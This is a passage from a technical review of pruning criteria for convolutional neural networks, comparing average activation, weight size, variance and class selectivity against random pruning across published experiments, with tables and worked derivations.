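| Weight size | 66.7 | 59.3 | 43.6 | 67.59 |
| Gradient size | 63.6 | 54.3 | 37.9 | 66.59 |

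Average activation scored 0.2 and 0.1 points higher than random choice in the first two columns and 0.6 and 0.4 points lower in the others. With 100,000 test images, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.15 points. Mittal and colleagues also give only one result for random choice in each column, without the spread over several random draws, so differences this small are weak evidence that either method is better.

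Entropy did worse than random choice in all four columns. When Mittal and colleagues tested entropy and the share of zeros under the same conditions, the share of zeros did better every time. Luo and Wu had concluded the opposite, but they compared their results with published figures for networks in which other researchers had pruned different layers.

The results before fine-tuning are stronger evidence against average activation. Mittal and colleagues measured accuracy immediately after pruning each layer and found that random choice did no more damage than the other criteria, except for weight size, which did less damage in the first four layers. A reliable criterion would have caused a smaller drop than random choice. The result agrees with the very weak correlation that Molchanov and colleagues found in AlexNet on ImageNet.

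The careful criteria did not speed up recovery either. Nearly all the networks, including the randomly pruned ones, reached their best accuracy after two epochs of fine-tuning on a tenth of the images.

Mittal and colleagues also used the pruned networks in Faster R-CNN, which finds and labels objects in a picture. Its detection score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.66 with the unpruned VGG-16. With half the filters removed, the score was 0.600 when the filters were chosen at random and 0.601 when they were chosen for their low average activation. With three quarters removed, the scores were 0.505 and 0.489, respectively.

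In another experiment, they fine-tuned and tested the networks on only 52 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With 50% of the filters pruned, average activation again performed about as well as random choice (81.6% accuracy against 82.0%). Even a score designed for the smaller task, using gradients from those 52 classes, did worse than random choice, at 79.5%.

### The disagreement over weight size

Li and colleagues, by contrast, had found that deleting the filters with the smallest weights from their VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 was better than deleting random ones in most layers, and in every layer when they deleted 90%.

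The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. When Mittal and colleagues pruned a VGG-16, pruning by weight size also beat pruning at random in every comparison, by 1.7 to 2.4 points after fine-tuning on a tenth of the images and by 0.6 points after fine-tuning on all of them. They considered this advantage too small to matter. But on a ResNet-50, random pruning did better in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 0.8 points.

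The experiments also differ in design. Li and colleagues pruned one layer at a time on an easier task and do not state whether they retrained the networks before this comparison. Without retraining, the results show the full effect of the choice of criterion. Mittal and colleagues pruned 11 layers and retrained after each, so retraining could repeatedly compensate for a poor choice of filters.

Weight size may therefore help identify which VGG-16 filters are safe to delete. Neither study provides such evidence for average activation. Li and colleagues did not compare it with random choice, and Mittal and colleagues found no consistent advantage.

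### How the network recovers

In *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning*, an extended version of the same work, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) examined which layers are responsible for the recovery. Retraining all layers of a pruned VGG-16 brought its accuracy to about 67%. Retraining only the convolutional layers gave 66.23%, while retraining only the fully connected layers gave 8%. The fully connected layers have most of the weights, but retraining them could not make up for the damage to the feature maps they received.

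Retraining only the pruned layer and its two neighbours gave 57.9%. Mittal and colleagues explain that when one layer adapts to a deletion, its output changes, so the next layer must adapt too, and so on through the network.

Fine-tuning also largely removed the property used to select the filters. In the 11th layer, keeping the half with the largest weights at first produced a lopsided distribution of weight sizes. After retraining, the distribution was again close to a bell curve, as it was with a randomly chosen half.

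Mittal and colleagues also tested whether it helps to preserve information from the deleted filters. They replaced each pair of neighbouring filters with its average instead of deleting half the filters at random. The network recovered to 65.76%, below the 67.01% for random deletion. Neighbouring filters in a layer usually detect unrelated patterns, so their average may detect neither.

It is less clear how much the surviving weights contribute. A VGG-16 with half the usual filters reached only 61.90% accuracy when Mittal and colleagues trained it from random weights, well below the pruned network. Luo and Wu's comparable network reached 67.00% from random weights, about two points below their pruned one. Li and colleagues found a small gap for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with an error of 6.88% from random weights and 6.60% after pruning. The gap was larger for ResNet-56, with an error of 8.69% from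 random weights and 6.94% after pruning.

Vadera and Ameen summarise a later study, *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2019), in which networks pruned by whole channels did as well or better when their remaining weights were replaced with random ones before training. If this holds, filter pruning is useful mainly for finding how many filters each layer needs, and which filters survive matters little. The earlier studies may have trained their networks from random weights too briefly, which would explain why their gaps vary so much.

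### What accuracy after fine-tuning can show

Final accuracy is the right measure for an engineer who will fine-tune anyway. It shows that a network of a certain size can do the task and how much accuracy is lost at the smaller size.

Recovering accuracy by retraining after pruning cannot show that the deleted filters were unimportant in the original network. Suppose an engineer deletes a random half of the filters and the network recovers. Deleting the other half instead should have led to about the same accuracy, because that half was just as random. If recovery proved that the deleted filters were unimportant, the same argument would make every filter in the network unimportant.

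Final accuracy can be used to compare pruning criteria if everything else is equal. The pruned networks must lose the same number of filters from each layer and receive the same fine-tuning. Random selection must be repeated several times to show how much results vary by chance. The unpruned network should also receive the extra training, so that a gain from training is not mistaken for a gain from pruning.

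Long fine-tuning makes differences between criteria harder to detect. At 50% pruning, the best and worst criteria in Mittal and colleagues' table are 5.0 points apart after fine-tuning on a tenth of the images, but 1.3 points apart after fine-tuning on all of them. The same increase in training data raised the accuracy of the randomly pruned network by about 10 points, so the amount of retraining mattered more than the choice of filters.

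A criterion can also fail this comparison and still be informative about some filters. Average activation may correctly identify a few dead filters, whose removal changes nothing, and then rank the rest no better than chance. When half of every layer is pruned, the dead filters make little difference to the result. Deleting only the lowest few percent and measuring accuracy before fine-tuning would better test whether average activation identifies dead filters.

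### Pruning comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work evaluates pruning criteria before retraining. Bingham and Helmich plot accuracy against the share of the network pruned and use the area under the curve to choose a criterion for a given network. Without retraining, the choice made a large difference on a small network for handwritten digits, where the area was 0.824 for the standard deviation of a filter's weights and 0.224 for their largest absolute value. The four criteria they compare all use weights alone, however, and do not include random choice.

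Sadaqa and Liu (2025), in *Compressing CNN models for resource-constrained systems by channel and layer pruning*, include a criterion based on activations: the rank of the feature map, which is the number of independent patterns needed to build its rows. A map of all ones and a map with a single non-zero value both have rank 1, while a map with complicated detail has a high rank. They pruned channels from a ResNet-56 for CIFAR-100, then removed a whole block of layers and fine-tuned the result. The unpruned network had an accuracy of 71.28%.

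| Criterion | Accuracy, channels pruned first | Accuracy, layers pruned first | Weights left, channels first | Time per image, channels first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map rank | 70.67% | 65.70% | 604,326 | 39.4 ms |
| Scale γ | 69.87% | 68.67% | 743,578 | 35.1 ms |
| Taylor score | 69.64% | 68.64% | 799,810 | 34.7 ms |
| Weight size | 69.48% | 68.48% | 803,900 | 34.3 ms |

When channels were pruned before layers, the activation criterion gave the highest accuracy and the fewest weights, although its network was the slowest of the four on a small onboard computer. When layers were pruned first, it gave the lowest accuracy by almost three points. Because the ranking of the criteria reverses with the order of the two pruning steps, it is not a stable measure of how well each criterion identifies important filters.

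The comparison also doesn't separate the choice of layers from the choice of filters within them. Pruning by feature map rank mostly removed filters from deep layers, while pruning by weight size mostly removed them from early ones, so the difference in accuracy may come mainly from the choice of layers. Sadaqa and Liu include no random baseline, which would need to remove the same number of filters from each layer as the criterion it is compared with.

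Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026) use activations in a more elaborate way in *Spectral Complex Autoencoder Pruning*. They combine each filter's feature map with the maps that its layer receives and train a small network to compress and reconstruct the combination. If the reconstruction is accurate, they treat the filter as redundant. Reconstruction accuracy doesn't measure how strong the filter's output is, so they add weight size to the score. On VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, pruning with the combined score removed 91% of the operations and 96% of the weights, and accuracy fell from 93.44% to 91.46%.

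The activation part of the combined score did badly on its own. Pruning a ResNet-110 for CIFAR-100 by reconstruction accuracy alone reduced its accuracy from 71.26% to 33.61%. But this also removed 97% of the weights, while the combined score removed 85% at the same cut-off, so the two pruned networks are not directly comparable.

Liu and colleagues also compared pruning criteria at equal compression. They name criteria based on weight size, distances between filters, and gradients, but not average activation or random choice. A random baseline would be especially useful at such extreme compression, because Mittal and colleagues tested random pruning only up to 75% of the filters per layer and did not expect networks to recover from losing 90%.

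## Why average activation and importance come apart

A filter's average activation measures only the size of its output. The effect of removing the filter also depends on how later layers weight that output, how much the output varies, and whether other filters carry the same information. A filter with a high average may therefore contribute nothing to the predictions, and one with a low average may determine some of them. This mismatch can come from arbitrary scale, constant output, rare firing, redundancy, or cancellation by later weights.

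### Scale

Differences in scale can distort a ranking within a layer as well as between layers. Suppose a filter has an average activation of 0.3, and we multiply its output by 10 and divide the next layer's weights for that output by 10. The average rises to 3.0, but each product of activation and weight stays the same, so the network computes the same function. If most filters in the layer average about 1, this one moves from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top.

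The ReLU permits the exchange because max(10x, 0) equals 10 · max(x, 0). In a network without batch normalization, the engineer multiplies the filter's weights and bias by 10. Batch normalization would cancel that change, so there the engineer multiplies γ and β instead:

10γ · (x − μ) / σ + 10β = 10y

Reading activations after batch normalization therefore does not protect a ranking against changes in γ and β.

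*Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes this exchange between γ and the next layer's weights. The paper's rule multiplies only γ, which is exact when β is zero. Otherwise, β must be multiplied by the same factor.

A similar problem arises in linear regression, where a large coefficient indicates an important variable only if all variables are on a common scale. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres makes the values a thousand times larger and the coefficient a thousand times smaller, but doesn't change the predictions. Ranking filters by average activation is like ranking the variables by the size of their values and ignoring the coefficients.

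Training probably does not produce extreme differences in scale by itself. Ye and colleagues note that gradient descent is very inefficient at making such exchanges, and the usual penalty on large weights also discourages extreme factors. But a factor of two or three is enough to reorder filters with similar averages.

A filter with this problem typically has a high average activation and unusually small outgoing weights, and removing it hardly changes the loss. To check a whole layer, an engineer can plot each filter's average activation against the size of its outgoing weights. If filters with high averages tend to have small outgoing weights, the averages partly reflect scale.

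### Constant output

Suppose a channel outputs 5.0 at every position on every image, and a filter in the next layer applies a weight of 0.2 to it. The channel then adds 1.0 to that filter's output everywhere. Deleting the channel and raising the filter's bias by 1.0 would leave every prediction unchanged. The channel carries no information about the image, even though it may have the highest average in its layer.

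Batch normalization produces such a channel when γ is zero, because the output is then β whatever the input. Ye and colleagues show how to remove it. If v is the sum of the weights that a filter in the next layer applies to the channel (nine weights for a 3 × 3 filter), the filter's new bias is

b_new = b + max(β, 0) · v

If the next layer has batch normalization, the engineer changes its stored mean instead:

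μ_new = μ − max(β, 0) · v

Replacing a constant channel with a bias is exact only if the next convolution has no padding. Many networks surround each map with zeros so that the output keeps the size of the input, and at the edge part of a 3 × 3 filter lies on these zeros. If the filter's nine weights are equal and add up to 0.2, a channel with the constant value 5 adds 1.0 in the interior, 0.67 along an edge and 0.44 in a corner, while the new bias adds 1.0 everywhere. Positions along an edge or in a corner make up 14% of a 28 × 28 map and 49% of a 7 × 7 map. Ye and colleagues fine-tune the network to repair the resulting error.

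They also create constant channels deliberately. After each training step, they move every γ towards zero by a small fixed amount, or set it to exactly zero if it is already closer than that. A channel keeps a nonzero γ only if the gradient of the loss is strong enough to counteract this shrinkage. Rescaling a γ of zero leaves it at zero, so the final test for a constant channel does not depend on scale, although scale does affect which channels reach zero during training.

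Setting a constant channel to zero, by contrast, can noticeably worsen the network's output. In the example, it lowers the next filter's output by 1.0 at every position before the ReLU, so an output of 0.6 becomes −0.4, which the ReLU turns into 0. The channel therefore appears important when measured by removal, even though a constant could replace it.

Pruning software can make the same mistake. Persand, Anderson and Gregg (2022), in *Domino Saliency Metrics*, set the bias in batch normalization to zero along with the filter's weights, so that the channel outputs zero and the software can remove it from memory. For a channel with γ = 0 and β = 5, this discards the constant that the next layer used. If the next layer has batch normalization, fine-tuning quickly repairs most of the damage, because the layer recomputes μ from each new batch, which cancels the effect of the missing constant.

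An engineer can recognise a constant channel by its high average and a standard deviation near zero over all positions and images. To test how the network uses the channel, the engineer can set its output to zero in one run and to its mean in another. If performance drops only when the output is set to zero, the network depends on the channel's level and not on its response to the image.

### The error of replacing a filter by its mean

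Few channels are exactly constant, but an engineer can replace any filter's output f with a fixed number c. Since f − c = (f − A) + (A − c), where A is the filter's average activation, the expected squared error is

E[(f − c)²] = E[(f − A)²] + 2 · (A − c) · E[f − A] + (A − c)²

The first term is the variance. The middle term is zero because f is on average equal to A. This leaves

E[(f − c)²] = Var(f) + (A − c)²

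Replacing a filter's output with a constant c gives the smallest mean squared error when c is the output's mean, A, and that error equals the variance. Setting the output to zero instead adds A² to the error. The table compares the two replacements for three filters.

| Filter's output | Average activation | Squared error with zero | Squared error with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 on every image | 5 | 25 | 0 |
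| 1 on half of the images, 3 on the others | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 on 1% of images, otherwise 0 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

If each deleted filter's output is replaced with its mean, the filter with the highest average is the safest to delete. For the filter that rarely fires, the choice of replacement constant hardly matters.

In a convolutional layer, the variance has to be taken over all positions and images. The variance of the pooled activations is too small because it leaves out the variation within each map. It is correct only when the next step is global average pooling, which discards that variation.

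### From face recognition to variance-based pruning

Variance has been used to prune channels since at least *Channel-level acceleration of deep face representations* (Polyak and Wolf, 2015). Polyak and Wolf wanted to run face recognition on devices with little computing power and suspected that face networks have less redundancy than networks for general object recognition.

Inbound pruning, the first of Vadera and Ameen's two methods, applies a filter's weights to one incoming channel, measures the overall size of the result for each image, and computes the variance of that size across images. If the variance is below a threshold, the method removes the connection between the channel and the filter. Because the measure includes the weights on the channel, it doesn't change when the channel is scaled up and those weights are scaled down by the same factor.

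The second method, Reduce and Reuse, applies the same idea to complete output maps and keeps those whose size varies most. It uses an extra layer of 1 × 1 filters to replace each deleted map with a weighted sum of the remaining ones. Both methods use the variance of a map's overall size, which can miss important changes. For example, if a single 16 moves from the left side of a map to the right, the map's overall size stays the same, so its variance is zero.

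Polyak and Wolf pruned one layer at a time and fine-tuned after each. Vadera and Ameen report that selection by variance did better than random selection, and that heavy pruning of the later layers markedly reduced accuracy. He, Chen and colleagues (2020) later also questioned weight size, the more common criterion. In *Feature Variance Ratio-Guided Channel Pruning for Deep Convolutional Network Acceleration*, they argued that in modern networks the size of a channel's parameters can vary independently of its importance.

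Berisha and colleagues combined selection by variance with mean replacement in 2025. They pruned only the MLPs of trained networks, which are pairs of fully connected layers with an activation function between them. They deleted hidden units, meaning the outputs of the first layer, in three steps:

1. Run images through the network and compute the mean and variance of each hidden unit after the activation function.
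2. Rank the hidden units of all MLPs together and delete those with the lowest variance.
3. Multiply each deleted unit's mean by its outgoing weights and add the results to the biases of the second layer.

They tested the method on ImageNet with DeiT and Swin, two families of vision transformers, and with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network whose design borrows from transformers. Fine-tuning lasted ten epochs.

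| Network | Hidden units deleted | Original accuracy | After pruning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base | 20% | 81.73% | 80.87% | 81.76% |
| DeiT-Base | 55% | 81.73% | 57.58% | 80.67% |
| Swin-Base | 55% | 84.71% | 62.61% | 83.61% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 50% | 82.90% | 16.80% | 81.30% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 50% | 85.51% | 57.10% | 83.40% |

Deleting 55% of DeiT-Base's hidden units removed 36% of its weights and made it 1.44 times as fast. Accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster, which fits how variance was distributed across the units. The 60% of units with the lowest variance accounted for about 10% of the total variance, but the next 15% accounted for another 10%.

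The mean correction preserved more accuracy than selection by variance did. With half of DeiT-Base's hidden units deleted, accuracy before fine-tuning was 66.4% with both, 55.2% with the correction alone, and 26.0% with selection by variance alone. SNIP, a gradient-based criterion, reached 53.2%, so selection by variance beat it only with the correction. Selection by weight size reached 0.4%. After fine-tuning, all five accuracies were between 78.9% and 81.0%.

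Accuracy after pruning also depended on where Berisha and colleagues measured the variance. It was 66.4% when they measured after the activation function, but 0.4% when they measured before it. These networks use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that compresses negative values into a narrow range just below zero. A unit's value can therefore vary widely among negative numbers before GELU and be almost constant after it.

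ConvNeXt is the most similar of these networks to those in which researchers have studied average activation. But its MLPs process each position separately, like 1 × 1 filters, so they do not have the problem at padded edges. Berisha and colleagues did not prune its larger filters or compare variance with average activation.

### When variance gives the right ranking

A small error in a unit's output need not mean a small change in the loss. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, works out when ranking by variance is justified. Let a_s be a unit's activation on image s, g_s the gradient of the loss on that image with respect to the activation, and h_s the curvature, which is the rate at which the gradient changes. Replacing the activation with c on all N images changes the average loss by approximately

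(1 / N) · Σ [g_s · (c − a_s) + ½ · h_s · (c − a_s)²]

If the gradient is zero on every image and the curvature has the same value h on all of them, the best constant is the mean, and the loss rises by

½ · h · Var(a)

Ranking units by variance then agrees with ranking them by this estimated damage, provided that h is also the same for every unit.

That last condition explains why variance solves the problem of constant output but not the problem of scale. A constant channel has zero variance at any scale. But multiplying a unit's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 raises its variance by a factor of 100. A given change in the activation then affects the loss only a tenth as much, so the curvature falls by a factor of 100 and the product of variance and curvature stays the same.

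The other conditions are also hard to meet. Even if the gradients average to zero over the images, the estimate still contains a term that depends on how the gradients vary with the activation. A unit that is active mainly on images where it lowers the loss matters more than its variance indicates.

For the usual classification loss, the conditions even conflict. As the probability P of the correct class approaches 1, both the gradient with respect to its class score and the curvature, P · (1 − P), approach zero. The curvature is 0.25 at P = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at P = 0.99, so errors count far more on uncertain images than on images the network classifies confidently.

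Asiaee tested the effect of scale on a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with 256 units in its last hidden layer. He multiplied each unit's output by a random factor between 0.01 and 100 and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor, which changed the class scores by less than 0.00001. Before and after rescaling, he selected the half of the units with the highest variance. He measured the overlap by dividing the number of units in both selections by the number in at least one. Identical selections give 1, and two random halves give about 1/3. The overlap was 0.35, barely more than chance, and limiting the factors to between 0.1 and 10 raised it only to 0.37. A score that multiplies the variance by the squared outgoing weights selected the same units every time.

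These factors are artificial, however. In a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100 and not rescaled, using variance to choose which half of the last layer's channels to keep gave 52.6% accuracy before fine-tuning, and using the score that includes the weights gave 53.4%. Scale apparently did little harm to the ranking in that layer, at least in this single run.

### Rare firing

The third filter in the table outputs 8.0 on 1% of images and averages 0.08. A filter that outputs a constant 0.1 ranks higher by average activation, although an engineer could remove it and add the constant to a bias.

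Suppose that the correct class scores 5 on those images and the only competing class scores 2, and that the filter contributes 4 of the 5 points through a weight of 0.5. Without the filter, the correct class scores 1, and its probability falls from 95% to 27%. The loss on each of these images rises by 1.26, but the average loss over all images rises by only 0.013. Overall accuracy can fall by at most one percentage point. Deleting ten such filters, each needed for a different 1% of the images, could lower accuracy by ten percentage points.

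Pruning by the share of zeros leads to this mistake even more directly, because a filter that outputs zero on 99% of images would be among the first removed. *Operation-Aware Soft Channel Pruning using Differentiable Masks* (2020) uses a similar rule for networks with batch normalization. The rule prunes a channel if γ and β imply that most of its activations will be zero after the ReLU. An earlier method based only on γ would keep that channel if γ is large. The newer rule correctly removes dead channels, but it may also wrongly remove a channel that detects something rare.

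Variance helps in part. A filter that outputs h on a share p of the images and zero on the rest has

A = p · h and Var = p · (1 − p) · h²

A filter that outputs 0.16 on half of the images and 0 on the rest also averages 0.08, but its variance is 0.0064, about a hundredth of the rare filter's 0.63. Variance is therefore higher for strong, rare responses than for weak, frequent ones with the same average. It still ranks the rare filter below the one that alternates between 1 and 3, even if no prediction depends on which of those two values the filter outputs.

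A filter with a low average activation but a high maximum may be more important than its average suggests. To check, an engineer can collect the images that activate the filter, remove it, and measure how the network's performance changes on those images alone. If most of them belong to one class, any damage will be concentrated in that class.

### Redundancy

Two filters that produce nearly the same feature maps have nearly the same average activation, so a cut-off will usually keep both or delete both, even though the network may need exactly one. Ranking by variance has the same problem because their variances are also nearly equal.

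Suppose two filters each output 2.0 on an image and each have a weight of 0.5 for the correct class. Together they give that class a score of 2.0, while the rival class scores 0.8. Removing either filter lowers the correct class's score to 1.0, which is still enough to win, so each filter looks unnecessary when tested alone. If both are removed, the score falls to 0 and the rival wins. An engineer can delete one filter without changing the score by adding its weight to the other's, because the remaining filter then contributes 1.0 × 2.0 = 2.0.

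Exact copies of filters may be uncommon in convolutional networks. Vadera and Ameen report that in 2017 RoyChowdhury and colleagues compared the weights within each layer and found far more similar pairs in fully connected networks than in convolutional ones. But filters with different weights can still produce similar maps, and a filter's map may be predictable from a combination of several others even if it resembles none of them. This wider redundancy seems common. Safaai and colleagues reversed much of the damage from removing a channel by predicting its output from eight others.

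Some pruning methods therefore score a group of channels together. *Channel Pruning for Accelerating Very Deep Neural Networks* (2017) looks for a small set of channels from which the next layer's output can still be reconstructed. It uses a regression with a penalty that sets some channels' coefficients to zero. It then deletes those channels and recalculates the weights on the rest by least squares. Vadera and Ameen report that doubling the speed of a VGG-16 this way did not reduce its top-five accuracy, and that making it five times as fast reduced it by 1.7 points. Pruning by weight size reduced it by 0.8 and 14.6 points at the same two speeds. Part of the advantage may come from recalculating the weights rather than choosing better channels.

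*Subspace Node Pruning* (2024) transforms a layer's activations into non-overlapping components, so that activity shared by several units counts only once. It also uses least squares to compensate for the units it removes, and it matched or exceeded the best published results on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DeiT.

A layer can have so many spare units that the pruning criterion hardly matters. Asiaee deleted up to three quarters of the hidden units in the last MLP of a DeiT-Tiny. The original network had 84.6% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. Before fine-tuning, the networks pruned by variance, by weight size or at random all had accuracies between 83.2% and 84.6%. After ten epochs of fine-tuning, a randomly pruned network had the highest accuracy, though each result came from a single run.

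Redundancy is likely when many filters have high averages but small removal effects. To check for it, an engineer can compute the correlation between the feature maps of every pair of filters, over all positions and images, and test each highly correlated pair by removing both filters. If removing both does much more damage than the two single removals combined, the filters are redundant. Recomputing the scores after each deletion also helps if they measure removal effects, because deleting one duplicate raises the other's score but leaves its average activation unchanged.

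### Cancellation by later weights

A filter's output can be large, variable and strongly weighted and still have no effect if later weights cancel it. For example, suppose each row of a 3 × 3 filter in the next layer has the weights −1, 0 and 1. If an incoming map is 4.0 everywhere, the positive and negative products add up to zero at every position away from the edges. The filter responds only to differences between left and right, so the map's overall level, which average activation measures, does not affect its output.

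Contributions can also cancel later in the network. Suppose a filter outputs 4.0 and two filters in the next layer each apply a weight of 0.5 to it, so it adds 2.0 to both. If their weights for a class are 1 and −1, the contributions to the class score are 2.0 and −2.0, which cancel. This requires both of these filters to have positive outputs with and without the added 2.0. If the ReLU sets one of them to zero on some images, the other contribution remains and the first filter affects the score.

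Two filters in the same layer can cancel each other as well. Let their activations be f_1 and f_2, and let w_1 and w_2 be the weights that the next layer applies to them. Replacing both with their means produces an expected squared error in the next layer's sum of

w_1² · Var(f_1) + w_2² · Var(f_2) + 2 · w_1 · w_2 · Cov(f_1, f_2)

The covariance in the last term measures how the two filters' activations vary together. For identical filters, it equals their variance. In the redundant case, where the variance is 1 and both weights are 0.5, replacing one filter gives an error of 0.25 and replacing both gives 1.0, twice the sum of the separate errors. If the weights are 0.5 and −0.5, replacing one filter still gives 0.25 but replacing both gives 0, so an engineer can delete the pair without loss but not either filter alone.

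A score for individual filters leaves out the last term, even if it includes the outgoing weights. To measure how much such interactions matter in the small CIFAR-10 network, Asiaee took random groups of 32 units and computed the matrix of second derivatives that describes how replacing two units together affects the loss. The entries for pairs of units accounted for 0.85 of the matrix's norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Each pair's entry was typically much smaller than the entry for a single unit, but a group of 32 units has 496 pairs.

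If removing a filter has little effect despite its high average activation and large outgoing weights, the cause may be cancellation or redundancy. Removing a highly correlated neighbour as well helps to distinguish them. If the two filters are redundant, the second removal does much more damage than it would alone. If they cancel each other, the second removal undoes the damage from the first. If no partner has either effect, the engineer can trace the change through the next layers to see where it disappears.

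## Filters that matter only for some classes

An average over the whole dataset mixes classes in which a filter is active with classes in which it is silent. Averaging over each class separately keeps them apart. The class average of filter k for class c is the mean of its pooled activations over the N_c images of that class:

A_k^c = (1 / N_c) · Σ F_k(image n of class c)

When every class has the same number of images, a filter's average activation is the mean of its class averages. The wheel filter averages 4 on bicycles and unicycles and 0 on the other 98 classes, so it has the same average activation as a filter that outputs 0.08 on every image.

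After the ReLU, a class average of exactly zero means that the filter output zero on every image of that class. Such zeros can be common. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) examined a fully connected layer in networks trained on four image datasets and found that, late in training, 51% to 79% of the units were inactive for some classes and active for others.

Comparing such counts between networks requires knowing how many filters each layer has. The last convolution of DenseNet-201, for example, has only 32. *CASE* (2025) reports that fewer than 20 channels per class were active in that layer, compared with several hundred in VGG, ResNet and ConvNeXt, and calls this unusually sparse, but 20 channels would be well over half of the layer's filters.

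### The selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience that reduces a filter's class averages to one number:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the highest class average and μ_rest is the mean over all other classes. If they are 3.0 and 1.0, the selectivity is 2.0 / 4.0 = 0.5. For activations measured after the ReLU, selectivity ranges from 0, for a filter with the same average in every class, to 1, for a filter that responds to a single class. The table gives four examples with 100 classes.

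| Class averages | Average activation | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for 2 classes, 0 for 98 | 0.08 | 0.98 |
| 4 for 50 classes, 0 for 50 | 2.00 | 0.34 |
| 2 for 50 classes, 1 for 50 | 1.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 for all classes | 1.00 | 0 |

If the 50 classes in the second and third rows are the animals, both filters could separate animals from everything else perfectly, yet their selectivity is low. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a filter with a little information about every class would have low selectivity, so they repeated their experiments with mutual information, which detects such filters.

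Multiplying a filter's output by ten leaves the index unchanged, so it avoids the problem of scale, but adding a constant changes it. For example, adding 10 to class averages of 3 and 1 lowers the selectivity to only 0.08, although the difference between them stays the same and the next layer's bias could cancel the added 10.

Chance also inflates the index when there are many classes and few images per class. Suppose a filter has no class preference and its pooled activations have a mean and standard deviation of 1. With 50 images per class, as in the ImageNet validation set, each class average has a standard error of 0.14. The highest of 1,000 such averages will be about 1.46, which gives a selectivity of 0.19 instead of 0.

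### Selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more than others in a fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, they counted each feature map as one unit. They set the output of one unit at a time to zero and compared the resulting damage with the unit's selectivity.

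In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and the increase in test loss was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks, it was −0.428, so removing more selective filters tended to increase the loss less. In the ResNet-50, too, removing selective filters was no more harmful than removing others. Mutual information gave similar results.

Part of the negative correlation could come from combining layers. Selectivity rose with depth, while removing filters did more damage in early layers, so selectivity and damage would be negatively correlated across the network even if they were unrelated within every layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed each layer separately, they still found a negative correlation in the early layers but none in the later ones.

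They concluded that selectivity is a poor indicator of importance and that highly selective units might even be harmful. They also warned that explaining a network through its most selective units could be misleading.

The result of a removal test can depend on the value that replaces a filter's output. In the CIFAR-10 networks, replacing many feature maps with their means did more damage than setting them to zero, although the mean gives the smallest squared error. This may be because many filters output zero on most images. Setting the wheel filter to zero changes nothing on 98% of images, while replacing it with its mean of 0.08 slightly changes its output on all of them, and these small changes can accumulate over many filters.

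### Accuracy on single classes

In 2018, Zhou and colleagues replied with the experiment in which removing a filter that responds to beds hardly affected overall accuracy but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points. They tested AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs in 365 scene classes. For each filter, they recorded the drop in overall accuracy and the largest drop in accuracy on any one class.

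In AlexNet trained on Places, removing a single filter never lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. But for more than half the filters in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a filter that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

The overall drop is small mainly because it is averaged over all classes. In the bed example, a drop of 0.2 points over 365 classes is a net loss of about 73 points when summed across classes, so the gains were far from cancelling the losses. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) later described Zhou and colleagues' result as a loss in some classes that gains in others often offset, but they found only slight gains in a few classes.

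Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective filters did less damage to overall accuracy, but found that it caused larger drops in accuracy for the worst-affected class. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, report that this second rank correlation was only about −0.22 (negative because a drop counts as a negative change), which accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks. They point out that some highly selective filters were critical for a class but many were unimportant.

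Selectivity is more useful for predicting which class removing a filter will harm most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict this from a filter's selectivity for each of the 365 classes, using the filters of three AlexNets. On the filters of two other AlexNets, it was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing.

The size of the effect depends on the network. Adding batch normalization to AlexNet reduced the largest drops in class accuracy, and so did dropout, which switches off random filters during training. Filters in newer networks may therefore be less specialised than those in AlexNet.

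*Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance* ran the reverse experiment on a VGG-11 trained on CIFAR-100. It silenced all the weights into the classification layer except those from one filter and recorded which classes the network could still recognise. Each filter mainly identified a small group of classes.

### Removing several filters

Removing one filter can have little effect on accuracy for a class because other filters carry the same information. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed filters in sequence, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Averaged over classes, removing five filters from AlexNet's last convolutional layer lowered class accuracy by about 28 percentage points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of filters at random made almost no difference.

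In the ski resort experiment by Bau and colleagues, the four most important filters responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing only these four lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing gives 50%). When Bau and colleagues instead kept only the 20 most important filters and removed the other 492 in the layer, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%, but accuracy over all 365 classes fell to 2.1%.

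Bau and colleagues repeated this for every class. Removing a class's top 20 filters left average accuracy on that class at 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by an average of only 3.6 points. They ranked the filters on training images and measured the damage on separate ones, so the result is not due to chance in the ranking. Small groups of filters can therefore be decisive for a class. The experiment did not test whether the selectivity index would find them, because Bau and colleagues chose the filters by the effect of removing them.

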